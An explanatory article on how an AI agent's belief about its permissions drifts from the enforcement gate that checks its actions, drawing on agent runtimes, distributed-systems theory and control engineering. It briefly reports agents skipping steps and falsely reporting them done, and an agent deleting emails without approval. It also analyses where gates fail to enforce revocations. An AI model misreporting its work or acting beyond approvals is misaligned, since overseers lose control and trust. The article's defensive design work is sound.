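# Desynchronized Belief States Between AI Planners and Their Enforcement Layers

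## How an agent's picture of its permissions can differ from the system that enforces them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, querying databases, sending messages, and deploying software. A model can misread its instructions or follow malicious ones hidden in a web page, so developers usually add a second system that checks each action before it runs. This system allows the action, refuses it, or holds it until a person approves. The model and the second system each rely on their own record of what the agent may currently do, and these records can stop matching. The agent may then propose actions that the second system will refuse, avoid actions that it would allow, or repeat an action that has already been carried out.

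The *planner* is the part of the agent, usually a language model, that decides which action to propose next. The *gate*, or enforcement layer, is the system outside the planner that rules on each proposed action, and a *refusal* is its decision not to carry one out, with or without a reason. The gate bases its decisions on the *gate state*, which is the authoritative record of the current mode, permissions, approvals, limits and remaining budget. The planner's *belief* is the gate state implied by its context and behaviour. The term does not imply inner experience. *Desynchronization* is a difference between the belief and the gate state when the planner proposes an action or a service carries it out.

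### The loop between planner and gate

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes the agent loop in enough detail to show where the model's picture of its permissions can differ from what the system enforces. Agentao is a runtime, the software that surrounds a model and runs its tool calls. At the start of a turn, it assembles the model's context from the user's request, the system instructions, the conversation so far, tool descriptions, stored memories and any constraints from the host application. The model returns a final response or proposes one or more tool calls. For each proposed call, the runtime uses the tool, its arguments, the current runtime state and the active policy to decide whether to allow, prompt (ask a person) or deny. It runs the allowed calls, adds their results to the context and goes back to the model. If it denies a call, it adds a message about the denial instead.

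In the algorithm Jin and colleagues describe, the runtime builds the planner's context once per turn and then only appends to it, but it checks every proposal against the current state, which includes the mode. In read-only mode, the runtime denies any tool that lacks a read-only label before checking most of the other rules. A single mode change can therefore reverse the decision for a whole class of actions while the planner's context remains unchanged.

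An agent's permissions can also change without anyone changing a setting. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) define a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it now proposes and the state of the wider organization. Under such a policy, an agent may lose permission to send outside email because it has read a confidential database. They also point out that instructions in a prompt make a forbidden action less likely but don't prevent it.

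Commercial products divide the work the same way. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the program enforces the permission rules, and instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts. If a user adds or removes a rule while the agent is working, the program applies the change from the next tool call in the same turn. According to Anthropic, the user can also switch a running session's permission mode at any time.

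### Why the planner works from a copy

The planner has no live view of any of this. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the API is stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with every request. If a tool result from an hour ago reads "mode: read-write", the application resends that line unchanged each time, even if the gate has since changed the mode.

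Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, describe tool results as snapshots and define when one is stale. Let *o* be what the agent saw when it read a resource *R* at step *i*. Then *o* is stale at a later step *j* if it is still in the context and differs from what reading *R* at step *j* would return. If *R* is the gate state, this defines an outdated permission reading. It doesn't quite define an outdated belief, since a planner may ignore a line in its context or infer the mode from something else.

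Models do rely on outdated information left in their context. In 40 question-answering tasks, Liu and colleagues altered a fact in a file, let the agent read it, and then restored the original. With the old reading still in context, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the answer that matched the restored files in 20 tasks, GLM 5.2 in 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24. Each model answered all 40 correctly when the files weren't changed. The tasks involved file contents rather than permissions and were constructed to make the old reading misleading, so the results don't measure how often permissions go stale in ordinary use.

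When the enforced permissions change, the software often leaves the earlier description of them in the model's context because model providers cache the unchanged beginning of each request, and editing that beginning makes the next request slower and more expensive. According to Anthropic, switching permission modes in Claude Code changes neither the system prompt nor the tool definitions. If a rule blocks one kind of command, such as deleting files, the model still sees the tool that runs it, and the program checks the rule only when the model attempts the call.

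The cheaper way to inform the model is to append a message. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* recommends this when, for example, a user toggles an auto-approve setting or the remaining token budget falls below a threshold. Claude Code itself adds some of these messages, such as notices about changed files. But the application has to detect the change and send the message, and the model may still ignore it. Anthropic warns that two of its smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, may ignore a system message that comes directly after a tool result, because their training to resist malicious instructions in tool results also makes them less likely to follow text in that position.

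The agent's copy of its permissions can also become wrong when the permissions themselves haven't changed. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the software replaces it with a summary, in a step called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed agents through a programming benchmark whose instructions contained three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the context. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case in which a summary omits a user's approval rule and the agent then deletes ten emails without approval. No gate enforced that rule. If one had, it would have refused the deletions, and the agent would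 still have been mistaken about a gate that had never changed.

Notes that an agent keeps between sessions have similar problems. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which memory stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. It also describes "authority collapse", in which rewriting a memory keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. For example, a note that finance approved a refund might lose the amount and the deadline. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

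Such notes usually lack *freshness metadata*, data attached to a piece of state that gives its source, its version, when it was read and when it expires. A *version*, or epoch, is a number that increases whenever the state or authority it labels changes.

Researchers have represented an agent's beliefs in different ways. *AgentProg* (2025), a system for agents that operate app screens, keeps a set of hypotheses about the current state and compares them with the screen. If the planner expects an editing form and the screen shows the home page, the system marks the old state invalid and starts a recovery routine. *The Gatekeeper Knows Enough* (2025) tries to avoid a separate belief by treating the structured record the agent holds as its understanding of the system. An invalid proposal leaves that record unchanged. For a planner without either mechanism, one can look for the latest statement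 about permissions in its context, ask it what mode it is in, or infer its belief from what it proposes. These methods won't always give the same answer. Knowingly acting against the gate state is a separate problem from having a wrong belief about it.

### Claimed state and authoritative state

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps two separate records of an agent's progress by design. The agent writes the *claimed state*, its own account of how far it has got. A separate program, the orchestrator, maintains the *authoritative state*, which the agent cannot write to. Before the orchestrator moves on to the next stage, a validator checks for actual files on disk instead of accepting the agent's report. If anything is missing, the orchestrator lists the missing items in the prompt and reruns the stage, up to a fixed number of attempts.

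Huang and colleagues wanted to stop agents from skipping steps and reporting them as done. They tested the StateGate system against three other set-ups on one security audit with a hidden flaw, and only StateGate found the flaw. One of the other set-ups produced 25,232 decompiled files and analysed 19. The test provides little evidence about desynchronization itself, because it used a single task and no permissions changed during it.

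StateGate's distinction between an agent's claim and the authoritative state still applies here, with one adjustment. StateGate is concerned with claims that were false when the agent wrote them, whereas an outdated permission was typically true when the agent recorded it, and the gate changed afterwards. Write protection keeps false claims out of the authoritative state, but it doesn't update the agent's claim. In StateGate, the list of missing items does that, and it is in effect a refusal with a reason.

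### Three ways to be wrong

A *stale permission* is a planner's belief that an action is still allowed after permission has been revoked. If the gate is up to date, it usually refuses the proposal, and the planner's work on it is wasted. If the gate is also out of date, the unauthorized action goes through.

A *stale restriction* occurs when the planner believes that the gate bars an action it would in fact allow, so the planner leaves permitted work undone. This error is hard to see from outside because the gate's log records proposals, and the planner never makes one. In the log, an agent that wrongly believes it may not deploy looks much like an agent with nothing to deploy.

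An *unknown outcome* is uncertainty about what has already happened. The agent sends a request, the connection drops, and the planner cannot determine whether the action reached its *commit*, the moment at which it takes lasting effect and nobody can withhold it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, use the example of an agent with authority to buy one item. After a timeout, the purchase may already have gone through, so a second attempt could buy a second item. Revoking the agent's authority blocks the second attempt but doesn't establish whether the first succeeded. Rereading the permissions doesn't help either, because the gate may have no more information than the planner. Someone has to query the service that received the request.

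Zhou and Zhang argue that until then, the workflow should count the item as possibly bought. Sending an identifier called an *idempotency key* with the request prevents a duplicate purchase, because the receiver carries out repeated copies only once. The service may still not report whether the first request succeeded. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore keeps the state the system has authorized separate from the state that results.

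### Which part is out of date

The gate, like the planner, can be outdated if it relies on an old copy of the authoritative record or on an approval it checked earlier and didn't recheck. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a deployment under a single approval, which the owner then revokes. The software package, target and specification stay the same, so a check on the resource's version passes, and the service deploys against the owner's policy. According to Santos-Grueiro, two widely used frameworks, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, run approved calls without rereading the approval.

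In a case like this, the planner's record of its permissions may match the gate's, so comparing the two will reveal no problem. The problem may not show in the finished work either. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) describes a configuration file that passes every functional test even though one contribution came from a writer whose permission had been revoked. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, usually without any mechanism detecting it.

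A plan can be outdated even when the planner and the gate both have up-to-date information about permissions. The planner chose its steps under the old permissions, and some are already under way, such as a message waiting in a queue or a task that a second agent is carrying out for the first. Correcting the planner's belief doesn't stop these steps, so somebody has to find the ones that depended on the old permissions and cancel or redo them.

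### A release agent with forty calls

Suppose a company asks an agent to release a new version of its web service. The agent has an *action budget*, a cap on the calls, tokens, money or time it may use in a task. Here the cap is 40 tool calls, including refused ones. At call 10, the agent checks its mode and finds it may write to production, the live system customers use. At call 12, an engineer freezes production and the gate makes it read-only. At call 25, the engineer lifts the freeze and the gate restores write access. No one tells the planner about either change.

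| Calls | Gate state for production | Planner's belief | What the planner does | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 | Writable | Writable | Reads the mode and prepares the release | None |
| 12–14 | Read-only | Writable | Finishes the preparations, then proposes the deployment at call 14; the gate refuses, giving the freeze as its reason | Stale permission |
| 15–24 | Read-only | Read-only | Tests on staging, a rehearsal copy of the service | None |
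| 25–40 | Writable | Read-only | Runs more tests, then reports that a freeze blocked the release | Stale restriction |

A refusal shows the state of the gate at one moment, and it goes out of date like any other reading. The refusal at call 14 corrects the planner's belief, but the belief is wrong for 19 of the 30 calls after the reading at call 10: three during the freeze and sixteen after it. An agent that ignored refusals and kept trusting its first reading would be wrong for only thirteen. It would keep proposing the deployment, waste much of its budget, and get the release out at call 25. This doesn't make ignoring refusals a good policy, because a freeze lasting past call 40 would leave that agent with no release and no budget.

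Small changes to the story produce the remaining cases. If the gate had kept its own copy of the mode from call 10, it would have allowed the deployment at call 14, during the freeze. If the agent had asked a second agent at call 11 to change the production database at a set time, that job would still be scheduled after the first agent learned of the freeze. If the agent had sent the deployment at call 11 and lost the connection, it would not know at call 12 which version customers were using. The gate would refuse a retry during the freeze, and the agent still couldn't tell whether the first attempt had succeeded. The gate would allow a retry after call 25, which might deploy the same release twice.

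## What distributed-systems theory says about acting on an old copy of state

The release agent's problem predates language models. A distributed system is a set of computers with separate memories that coordinate by sending messages, so each computer acts on copies of facts that another may have since changed. Much of what engineers know about such copies also applies to a planner and a gate.

### Check-then-act errors

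In a check-then-act error, a program reads a fact that permits some action, another program changes the fact, and the first program then acts on what it read. Every step of the code can be correct, and the error appears only when the change falls between the read and the action. The release agent made this error at call 14, and the gate caught it by reading the mode again. If the gate itself makes this error, there may be no later check to catch it.

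*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a team can spend at most 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts.

| Step | Transfer A | Transfer B | Team's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads 9 and allows it | | 9 |
| 2 | | Gate reads 9 and allows it | 9 |
| 3 | Takes effect | | 10 |
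| 4 | | Takes effect | 11 |

Each check was correct for the state it read, but the two transfers together exceed the limit. A database that tests only for conflicts between account records finds none, because the transfers debit different accounts. They conflict through the spending total, which both checks read and both transfers change. Peng and Wu call the result stale authorization.

Human approval lengthens the gap between checking a transfer and executing it. Suppose transfer A needs a manager's consent. The gate evaluates it at 9 credits and passes it to the manager, and transfer B goes through in the meantime. The manager then approves A, which is correct given the figures in the request. If the system treats that approval as final, the team again reaches 11. If it checks the total again, it denies A, and the manager's approval has no effect.

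Delegation can produce the same excess. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two other agents, each with a limit of one. Both obey their limits, and the task ends with two items. The remedy is to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

### MasuGate

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, makes the gate's check and the action behave as one step. A policy author writes a rule, such as one that denies any transfer that would push a team's spending over the last 24 hours above its limit. The service that holds the data declares which shared state each rule reads and which state each action reads or changes. For each request, MasuGate locks the relevant state, evaluates the rule, carries out the action if the rule allows it, and releases the lock. Requests involving other teams' budgets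 can proceed at the same time. The agent receives the result of its request rather than a permission it could use later.

For slow approvals, MasuGate can reserve the credit while the manager decides. When MasuGate then checks transfer B, 9 credits are spent and 1 is reserved, so it denies B and A's approval stays valid.

The correctness condition, policy-state serializability, concerns all the operations that have ended in an allow or a deny. It must be possible to arrange them in a single order, with any operation that finished before another began placed first, so that each decision is the one the policy gives on the state immediately before it. Write *S* for that state, *q* for the request, *V* for the values the policy looks up, *P* for the policy and *E* for the effect of the action. Then:

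decision = *P*(*q*, *V*(*S*, *q*))

next state = *E*(*S*, *q*) if the decision is allow, and *S* if it is deny

The 11-credit run fails this condition. Whichever transfer comes second, 10 credits have already been spent before it, so the policy would deny it. Peng and Wu prove that MasuGate meets the condition if the services' declarations are complete, the services carry them out faithfully, and every change to the relevant state passes through MasuGate. The guarantee does not cover an administrator's script that writes directly to the database.

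Peng and Wu tested a prototype of MasuGate with scripted requests and no language model. In one test, 256 transfers competed for a budget that had room for 50. A plain check followed by a transfer let through an average of 79.4 over five runs. Cedar, a policy engine that received the spending total with each request, let through 80.8. MasuGate let through exactly 50, as did a single lock over the whole system and a hand-written database transaction. With 10 milliseconds of work per action, MasuGate handled 86.4 operations a second and the single lock handled 52.7, but with no such work MasuGate was slightly slower. Its advantage over the hand-written transaction is that people can change a rule with few edits to the trusted code that carries out the action.

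In the approval test, one transfer waited for a person's approval while 16 unrelated transfers and one that competed for the same budget arrived. Holding a single lock during the wait preserved the approval but blocked all 16 unrelated transfers. Releasing the lock and rechecking later let the 16 through, but the competing transfer used up the budget and voided the approval. Reservations avoided both problems. With 64 teams, they still preserved every approval, but only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished during the one-second wait.

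The most informative comparison comes from a simulated purchasing task. On average, Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed 71.6 workflows, including 12.6 based on outdated state. Omnigent, another governance system, completed 107.6, including 41.4 based on outdated state. MasuGate completed 70.6, all valid. The Microsoft toolkit has a component that checks and charges each agent's daily cost in one step, and that limit held in every run. The violations involved team budgets and stock, which the toolkit checked before the database changed them. Because the toolkit failed only where there was a gap between the check and the change, that gap is the likely cause. The rates mean little outside the test, because Peng and Wu directed half the workflows at the same few teams and items to provoke conflicts.

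MasuGate doesn't correct the planner's belief. A planner that read "9 of 10 credits spent" an hour ago will keep planning to spend the last credit until it gets a refusal or reads the total again.

### How often a polled belief is outdated

The simplest way to keep a belief current is to poll, rereading the gate state at regular intervals. *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina) analyses polling for search engines that keep copies of web pages, and its reasoning applies equally to a planner.

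Suppose the gate state changes at random moments, at an average rate λ, with each change independent of the others (a Poisson process). The chance of no change over a period *t* is then e^(−λt). The planner reads the state every *T* hours, and each reading takes *d* hours to arrive. A reading that arrived *u* hours ago therefore describes the gate as it was *d* + *u* hours ago, and no change has happened since with probability e^(−λ(d+u)). Between one arrival and the next, *u* runs evenly from 0 to *T*, so the average of this probability is:

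(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λ(d+u)) du = e^(−λd)(1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

The chance that the gate state has changed since the last reading is one minus this:

1 − e^(−λd)(1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

With *d* = 0, the part after the first minus sign is Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for the freshness of a copy. Take one change every two hours on average (λ = 0.5 per hour), a reading every ten minutes (*T* = 1/6 hour) and no delay. Then λT = 1/12, e^(−1/12) is about 0.92004, and (1 − 0.92004) × 12 is about 0.9595. The reading is out of date about 4% of the time. Other schedules at the same rate of change give:

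| When the planner reads the gate state | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|
| Every 10 minutes, no delay | 4% |
| Every 10 minutes, 2-minute delay | 6% |
| At random moments, 10 minutes apart on average, no delay | 8% |
| Every hour, no delay | 21% |
| Every 4 hours, no delay | 57% |

The third row uses Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula for purely random polling. That row may fit an agent that checks its mode only when a subtask happens to require it better than the first row does.

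The formula treats the planner's belief as wrong after any change since the last reading, even if a later change has reversed it. But if an engineer freezes production and lifts the freeze between two readings, the belief is right again. For a gate that flips between two modes at the same average rate, the belief is wrong 38% of the time with four-hourly readings, not the 57% in the table. With readings every ten minutes, the difference is negligible.

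The assumption that changes are random and independent matters more. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that it described real web pages well, using data from 270 sites over four months. Changes to a gate may be less random, because people may impose freezes during working hours, or several at once during an incident. *On Sample-Path Staleness in Lazy Data Replication*, by Li, Cline and Loguinov, analyses copies whose updates and refreshes follow other patterns. An agent's own actions can also change the gate state. Every call reduces its budget, and under the policies Kaptein and colleagues describe, reading a confidential database can end its permission to send email. These changes cluster when the agent is active, so the share of its proposals that rest on an outdated reading can be much higher than the share of time that the reading is outdated. The formula also assumes that the planner adopts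 each new reading, but a language model may not if an older one is still in its context.

### Leases

A lease can remove this uncertainty by limiting what the gate may do. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed the idea for workstations that keep copies of files from a server. With each copy, the server guarantees that for a fixed term nobody will change the original without the holder's approval. When someone wants to write to the file, the server requests approval from each holder, which discards its copy and approves. If a holder doesn't answer, the server waits for that holder's lease to expire. In their model of one file system, a ten-second lease on an unshared file cut consistency traffic to a tenth of what checking at every read required.

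Suppose a gate gives a planner a ten-minute lease on the fact that production is writable, so the planner can be certain of it for those ten minutes. One minute in, an engineer orders a freeze. If the agent's software answers the gate's request to end the lease early, the freeze starts at once. If the agent has lost its connection, the gate must wait nine more minutes, and production stays writable throughout. Under ten-minute polling, the freeze would have started immediately, but the planner would have been out of date about 4% of the time. The lease gives the planner certainty, but it can delay a new restriction by up to its full length, which is most harmful in an emergency. A lease on a *restriction* is less harmful in this respect, because it can only delay when the gate lifts the restriction.

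An expiry time alone doesn't make a lease. Gray and Cheriton contrast leases with the internet's domain name system, in which a server attaches a lifetime to each answer but may change the record before then. Similarly, a permission marked "valid until 15:00" is only a prediction if the gate can revoke it earlier. The weakness of notifications is that they may not arrive. The Andrew file system told clients when a file changed, but if it couldn't reach a client, it let the change proceed, and the client might use its old copy until its next poll, up to ten minutes later. A planner that relies on notices appended to its context can likewise act on old state when a notice doesn't arrive.

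Leases also depend on clocks. If the gate's clock runs fast or the planner's runs slow, the gate may impose a restriction while the planner still counts its lease as valid.

### Fencing tokens and version checks

A program can also go on acting after its lease has ended. Kleppmann (2016) describes this in a critique of Redlock, a lock algorithm for the Redis data store. A program obtains a lease on a file and then pauses for longer than the lease lasts. A second program obtains the next lease and writes to the file. The first then resumes, still treating its lease as valid, and overwrites the new data. Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, because the program can pause between the check and the write, or the network can delay the write request. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. An AI agent could pause while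 waiting for a long model response, or for an afternoon while waiting for someone's approval.

Kleppmann's solution is a *fencing token*, a number that increases with each new lease and accompanies every write. The first program holds token 33 and the second holds 34. Once the storage service has processed a write with 34, it rejects any write with 33. The developers of etcd, a data store that offers such leases, publish two small programs that reproduce the failure and show the fix.

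This protection can fail to revoke a permission because Kleppmann's storage service receives the higher number only when a write carries it. If an engineer freezes production and no write follows with token 34, the service will still accept the agent's token 33. To enforce the freeze, the gate must send the new number to the service, or the service must fetch it before each commit. Even then, as Zhou and Zhang point out, revocation can stop only what hasn't happened yet. It blocks future requests, but stopping one already submitted requires the cooperation of the service that received it, and nobody can recall information that a recipient already has.

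An *optimistic version check* lets the planner work without a lease or lock. The planner records the version of the gate state it read and attaches it to its proposal. At the commit, the service carries out the action only if that version is still current, comparing and acting in one indivisible step. If the version has changed, someone has to reread the state and decide again. In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) similarly require a gate to check and commit against the same version of the state, or to recheck if the version has changed. They haven't implemented this requirement.

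A version check protects only the state that the version covers. In the deployment Santos-Grueiro describes, the check passed even though the owner had revoked the approval, because the resource's version didn't include the approval. If the version covered everything, an unrelated change, such as one to another team's budget, would block the deployment.

With optimistic checks, a restriction takes effect at once, but the planner can lose work it has already done. If the gate state changes every two hours on average and each change forces a fresh start, a ten-minute plan has about a 92% chance of finishing before a change, and a two-hour plan about 37%. Long tasks may therefore do better with a reservation, or with a recheck that discards only the steps the change affects.

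### Common knowledge

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) proves a limit on what parties such as a planner and a gate can achieve by confirming every change to each other. In the version of the framework it uses most, a party knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation consistent with what the party has observed. Knowledge in this sense is never false, unlike a planner's belief. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

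In an old puzzle, two generals will win if they attack together and lose if either attacks alone, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on.

No number of messages is enough to guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose some protocol works with *k* + 1 delivered messages. Whoever sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together, the other has to attack even if the message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the protocol works with *k*. Repeating the argument brings the number down to zero, but with no messages the generals have no plan to attack.

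Halpern and Moses generalize this to any channel on which messages may stop arriving at any time and a party that hears nothing cannot rule out that its own messages were lost. On such a channel, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without them. Some facts do become common knowledge without messages. If everyone shares a clock, for example, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five. The same limit on what messages can achieve holds if every message eventually arrives but could take any length of time.

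A planner and a gate that communicate over such a channel therefore cannot make a new mode common knowledge by exchanging messages, so messages cannot guarantee that the planner changes its plan at the same instant as the gate changes its mode. They can still coordinate with high probability if messages usually get through.

In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) argues that if an action requires some condition, whoever performs the action must know that the condition holds. Common knowledge is necessary only when several parties must act simultaneously. Moses's example is a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. When it loses contact with the bank, it has to turn away even a customer who has enough. In an agent system, the gate or the service behind it performs the action, so that component, rather than the planner, needs to know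 at the commit that the action is permitted. A gate that reliably checks the authoritative record at the commit can stop every barred action that passes through it, whatever the planner believes. A gate cut off from that record has to refuse, as the cash machine does, and some of its refusals will block permitted work.

Under the stricter requirement that the planner never *propose* a barred action, the planner must know that an action is allowed at the moment it proposes it. An ordinary message cannot provide this knowledge if the gate can change mode after sending it. The message can still provide a fact that stays true, such as that production was writable at version 7. For the planner to know the *current* mode, the system must restrict when the gate can change it, as a lease does.

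Announcing changes in advance is another way to do this. Halpern and Moses show that if messages always arrive within a known time and clocks differ by no more than a known amount, the parties can agree on a fact as of a stated clock reading. If messages arrive within five seconds and clocks differ by at most one second, a gate could announce a freeze that begins six seconds later. That is enough for most coordination, but it delays the freeze and fails if the message can get lost. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a definition of common knowledge that can apply in changing settings where the traditional kind doesn't arise.

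The theorem also doesn't explain why many of today's planners are out of date. The surrounding software never sent them an update, even when a reliable channel was available, and better software could fix this.

### From possible failures to actual rates

Results of this kind can show that a failure is possible, as the 11-credit schedule does, or that it cannot happen under stated assumptions, as Peng and Wu's proof does. They don't show how often real agents fail. The staleness formula needs a value for λ, which can only come from records of actual deployments. Theory also can't establish whether a language model will use a notice that reaches it. Under Halpern and Moses's usual definition, a party knows everything that follows from its observations, however much computation it would take to work that out. But a planner may have the latest mode in its context and still propose an action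 that the mode forbids, and only observing agents at work can show how common that is.

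## What control engineering says about commands that are limited or overridden

Engineers who design controllers for ships, aircraft and factories have long dealt with a version of this problem. A controller sends a command, something limits or replaces it before it reaches the machine, and the controller keeps calculating as if the machine had received the original command. Engineers have exact models of the remedies, so they can work out how much each one helps and what it depends on.

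### Integrator windup

Many controllers add up past errors, the differences between the value they should maintain and the value they measure. If a steady current pushes a boat off course, the accumulated error grows, and the controller turns the rudder further until it cancels the current. Engineers call the part that adds up the errors an integrator, and the part that carries out the command, such as the rudder's motor, an actuator.

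Once the rudder has turned as far as it can, a larger command makes no difference, but the integrator keeps adding. When the error changes sign, the controller first has to work off the excess, and the rudder stays at its limit in the meantime. This is *integrator windup*. A standard remedy, *back-calculation*, feeds the difference between the commanded and the applied input back to the integrator. For a controller that consists only of an integrator with gain 1, the command *u* then changes at the rate:

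du/dt = e − K(u − v)

Here *e* is the error, *v* is the input the actuator applies, and *K* is the feedback gain. Within the limits, *u* equals *v*, so the correction is zero.

Suppose the actuator can apply at most 5, and the error is +1 for 10 seconds and then −1. Without correction, the command passes 5 after 5 seconds and reaches 10 after 10 seconds. It then falls by 1 a second, so the actuator stays at its limit for 5 seconds after the error changes sign.

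With *K* = 5, the command above the limit follows du/dt = 1 − 5(u − 5) and settles at 5.2, where the correction cancels the error. After the error changes sign, the excess x = u − 5 follows dx/dt = −1 − 5x, starting from 0.2. The solution is:

x(t) = 0.4e^(−5t) − 0.2

This reaches zero when e^(−5t) = 1/2, so t = (ln 2)/5, or about 0.14 seconds.

| Time | Error | Command without correction | Applied | Command with feedback | Applied |
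|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | +1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Just before 10 s | +1 | 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 5 |
| 12 s | −1 | 8 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 15 s | −1 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The uncorrected delay grows the longer the actuator stays at its limit. If the error had stayed at +1 for 100 seconds, the actuator would have needed another 95 seconds to leave its limit. With feedback, it would still have needed 0.14 seconds.

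In *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation*, Sarhadi (2026) tested corrections of this kind on a computer model of REMUS, an autonomous underwater vehicle. The rudder could turn up to 20 degrees either way, at up to 30 degrees a second. Two simple controllers used the difference between the commanded and the applied rudder angle. One subtracted four times the difference from its command, and the other fed it to an integrator. Sarhadi compared them with model predictive control, a more demanding method that repeatedly works out the best sequence of commands within known limits.

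All three controllers followed a series of abrupt heading changes, whereas the versions that ignored the limits became unstable. The two simple controllers tracked the heading slightly more closely than model predictive control but moved the rudder 59% and 31% more. They also tolerated only 0.12 and 0.37 seconds of additional delay before becoming unstable, compared with 1.45 seconds for model predictive control. The test was a simulation of one simplified vehicle at one speed, and Sarhadi warns that the findings may not carry over to all systems.

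### Reporting what was applied

Sarhadi describes windup broadly, as an inconsistency between a controller's output and its internal state when something limits the output, and notes that it can occur without an integrator. A language-model planner can get into a similar state. Suppose it proposes buying ten software licences and the gate cuts the order to five. If the context records only the proposal, the planner will assign ten licences. The same remedy applies, so the software should report both what was proposed and what was applied, as in "requested 10, bought 5". After a refusal, it should report that nothing happened.

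The analogy is weaker for what the report achieves. A controller applies the correction by arithmetic, and the gain determines how quickly the excess disappears. A message in a planner's context has no such gain. It may have no effect on the model's next plan or too large an effect, and only experiments on agents after a refusal can measure how often either happens. Many refusals are also all-or-nothing, as when a gate either deploys a new version or doesn't, so there is no numerical difference to subtract.

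The two cases also differ when a restriction ends. In the example above, the controller keeps commanding 5.2 against a limit of 5. If someone raises the limit to 8 while the error is still +1, the actuator immediately applies more. The release agent stopped proposing the deployment after the refusal at call 14. From then on, there was no difference between proposed and applied actions to report, and nothing revealed that the freeze had ended at call 25. Reporting applied actions corrects a planner's record of what it has done, but it cannot correct an outdated belief that an action is restricted if the planner has stopped proposing that action.

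### Shields

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers use the term *shield* for a gate that keeps the agent from taking unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A shield in front of the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A shield behind the agent lets it choose any action and replaces the action only if it is unsafe.

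Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call these a pre-shield and a post-shield and define both in terms of risk. The risk of an action is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. A pre-shield offers the agent every action whose risk is at or below a threshold, or the least risky actions if none qualifies. A post-shield lets an action through if its risk is within the threshold and otherwise replaces it with another, such as braking.

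An agent behind a pre-shield cannot propose a barred action if the shield's list is current, but its plan may still rely on later actions that the shield won't offer then. A post-shield can produce the same false record as a limited actuator. If the agent chooses to accelerate, the shield brakes instead and the outcome is good, the agent may learn that accelerating was a good choice. Pranger and Könighofer therefore warn that corrected actions may bias learning.

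An agent that works behind a shield doesn't necessarily learn what the shield forbids. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a shield blocked moves that risked a collision. Some agents trained with "informed" shields, which also gave them a penalty of 100 points for each blocked move. After 270,000 training steps, each agent played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 with none. These are the results for agents whose rewards encouraged risky play:

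| How the agent trained | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, the four agents did about equally well. Without one, the agent that had trained unshielded won most often, and training with penalties closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early to be clear, because the shield penalized moves that could lead to a crash later, while the unshielded agent learned from the crashes themselves. The experiment is mainly of historical interest for language-model agents, since they can read a refusal and its reason without retraining. But it does show that good behaviour behind a gate is poor evidence that an agent has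 learned the gate's rules.

Pranger and Könighofer's newer tests used two grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In one, the agent crossed slippery tiles beside lava. Unshielded agents learned to reach the goal reasonably often but kept falling into the lava throughout training, while shielded agents earned high rewards early and seldom fell. In the other, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent, and only the shielded agents learned to avoid it reliably. These tests compared learning with and without a shield but didn't repeat the earlier test of removing it afterwards.

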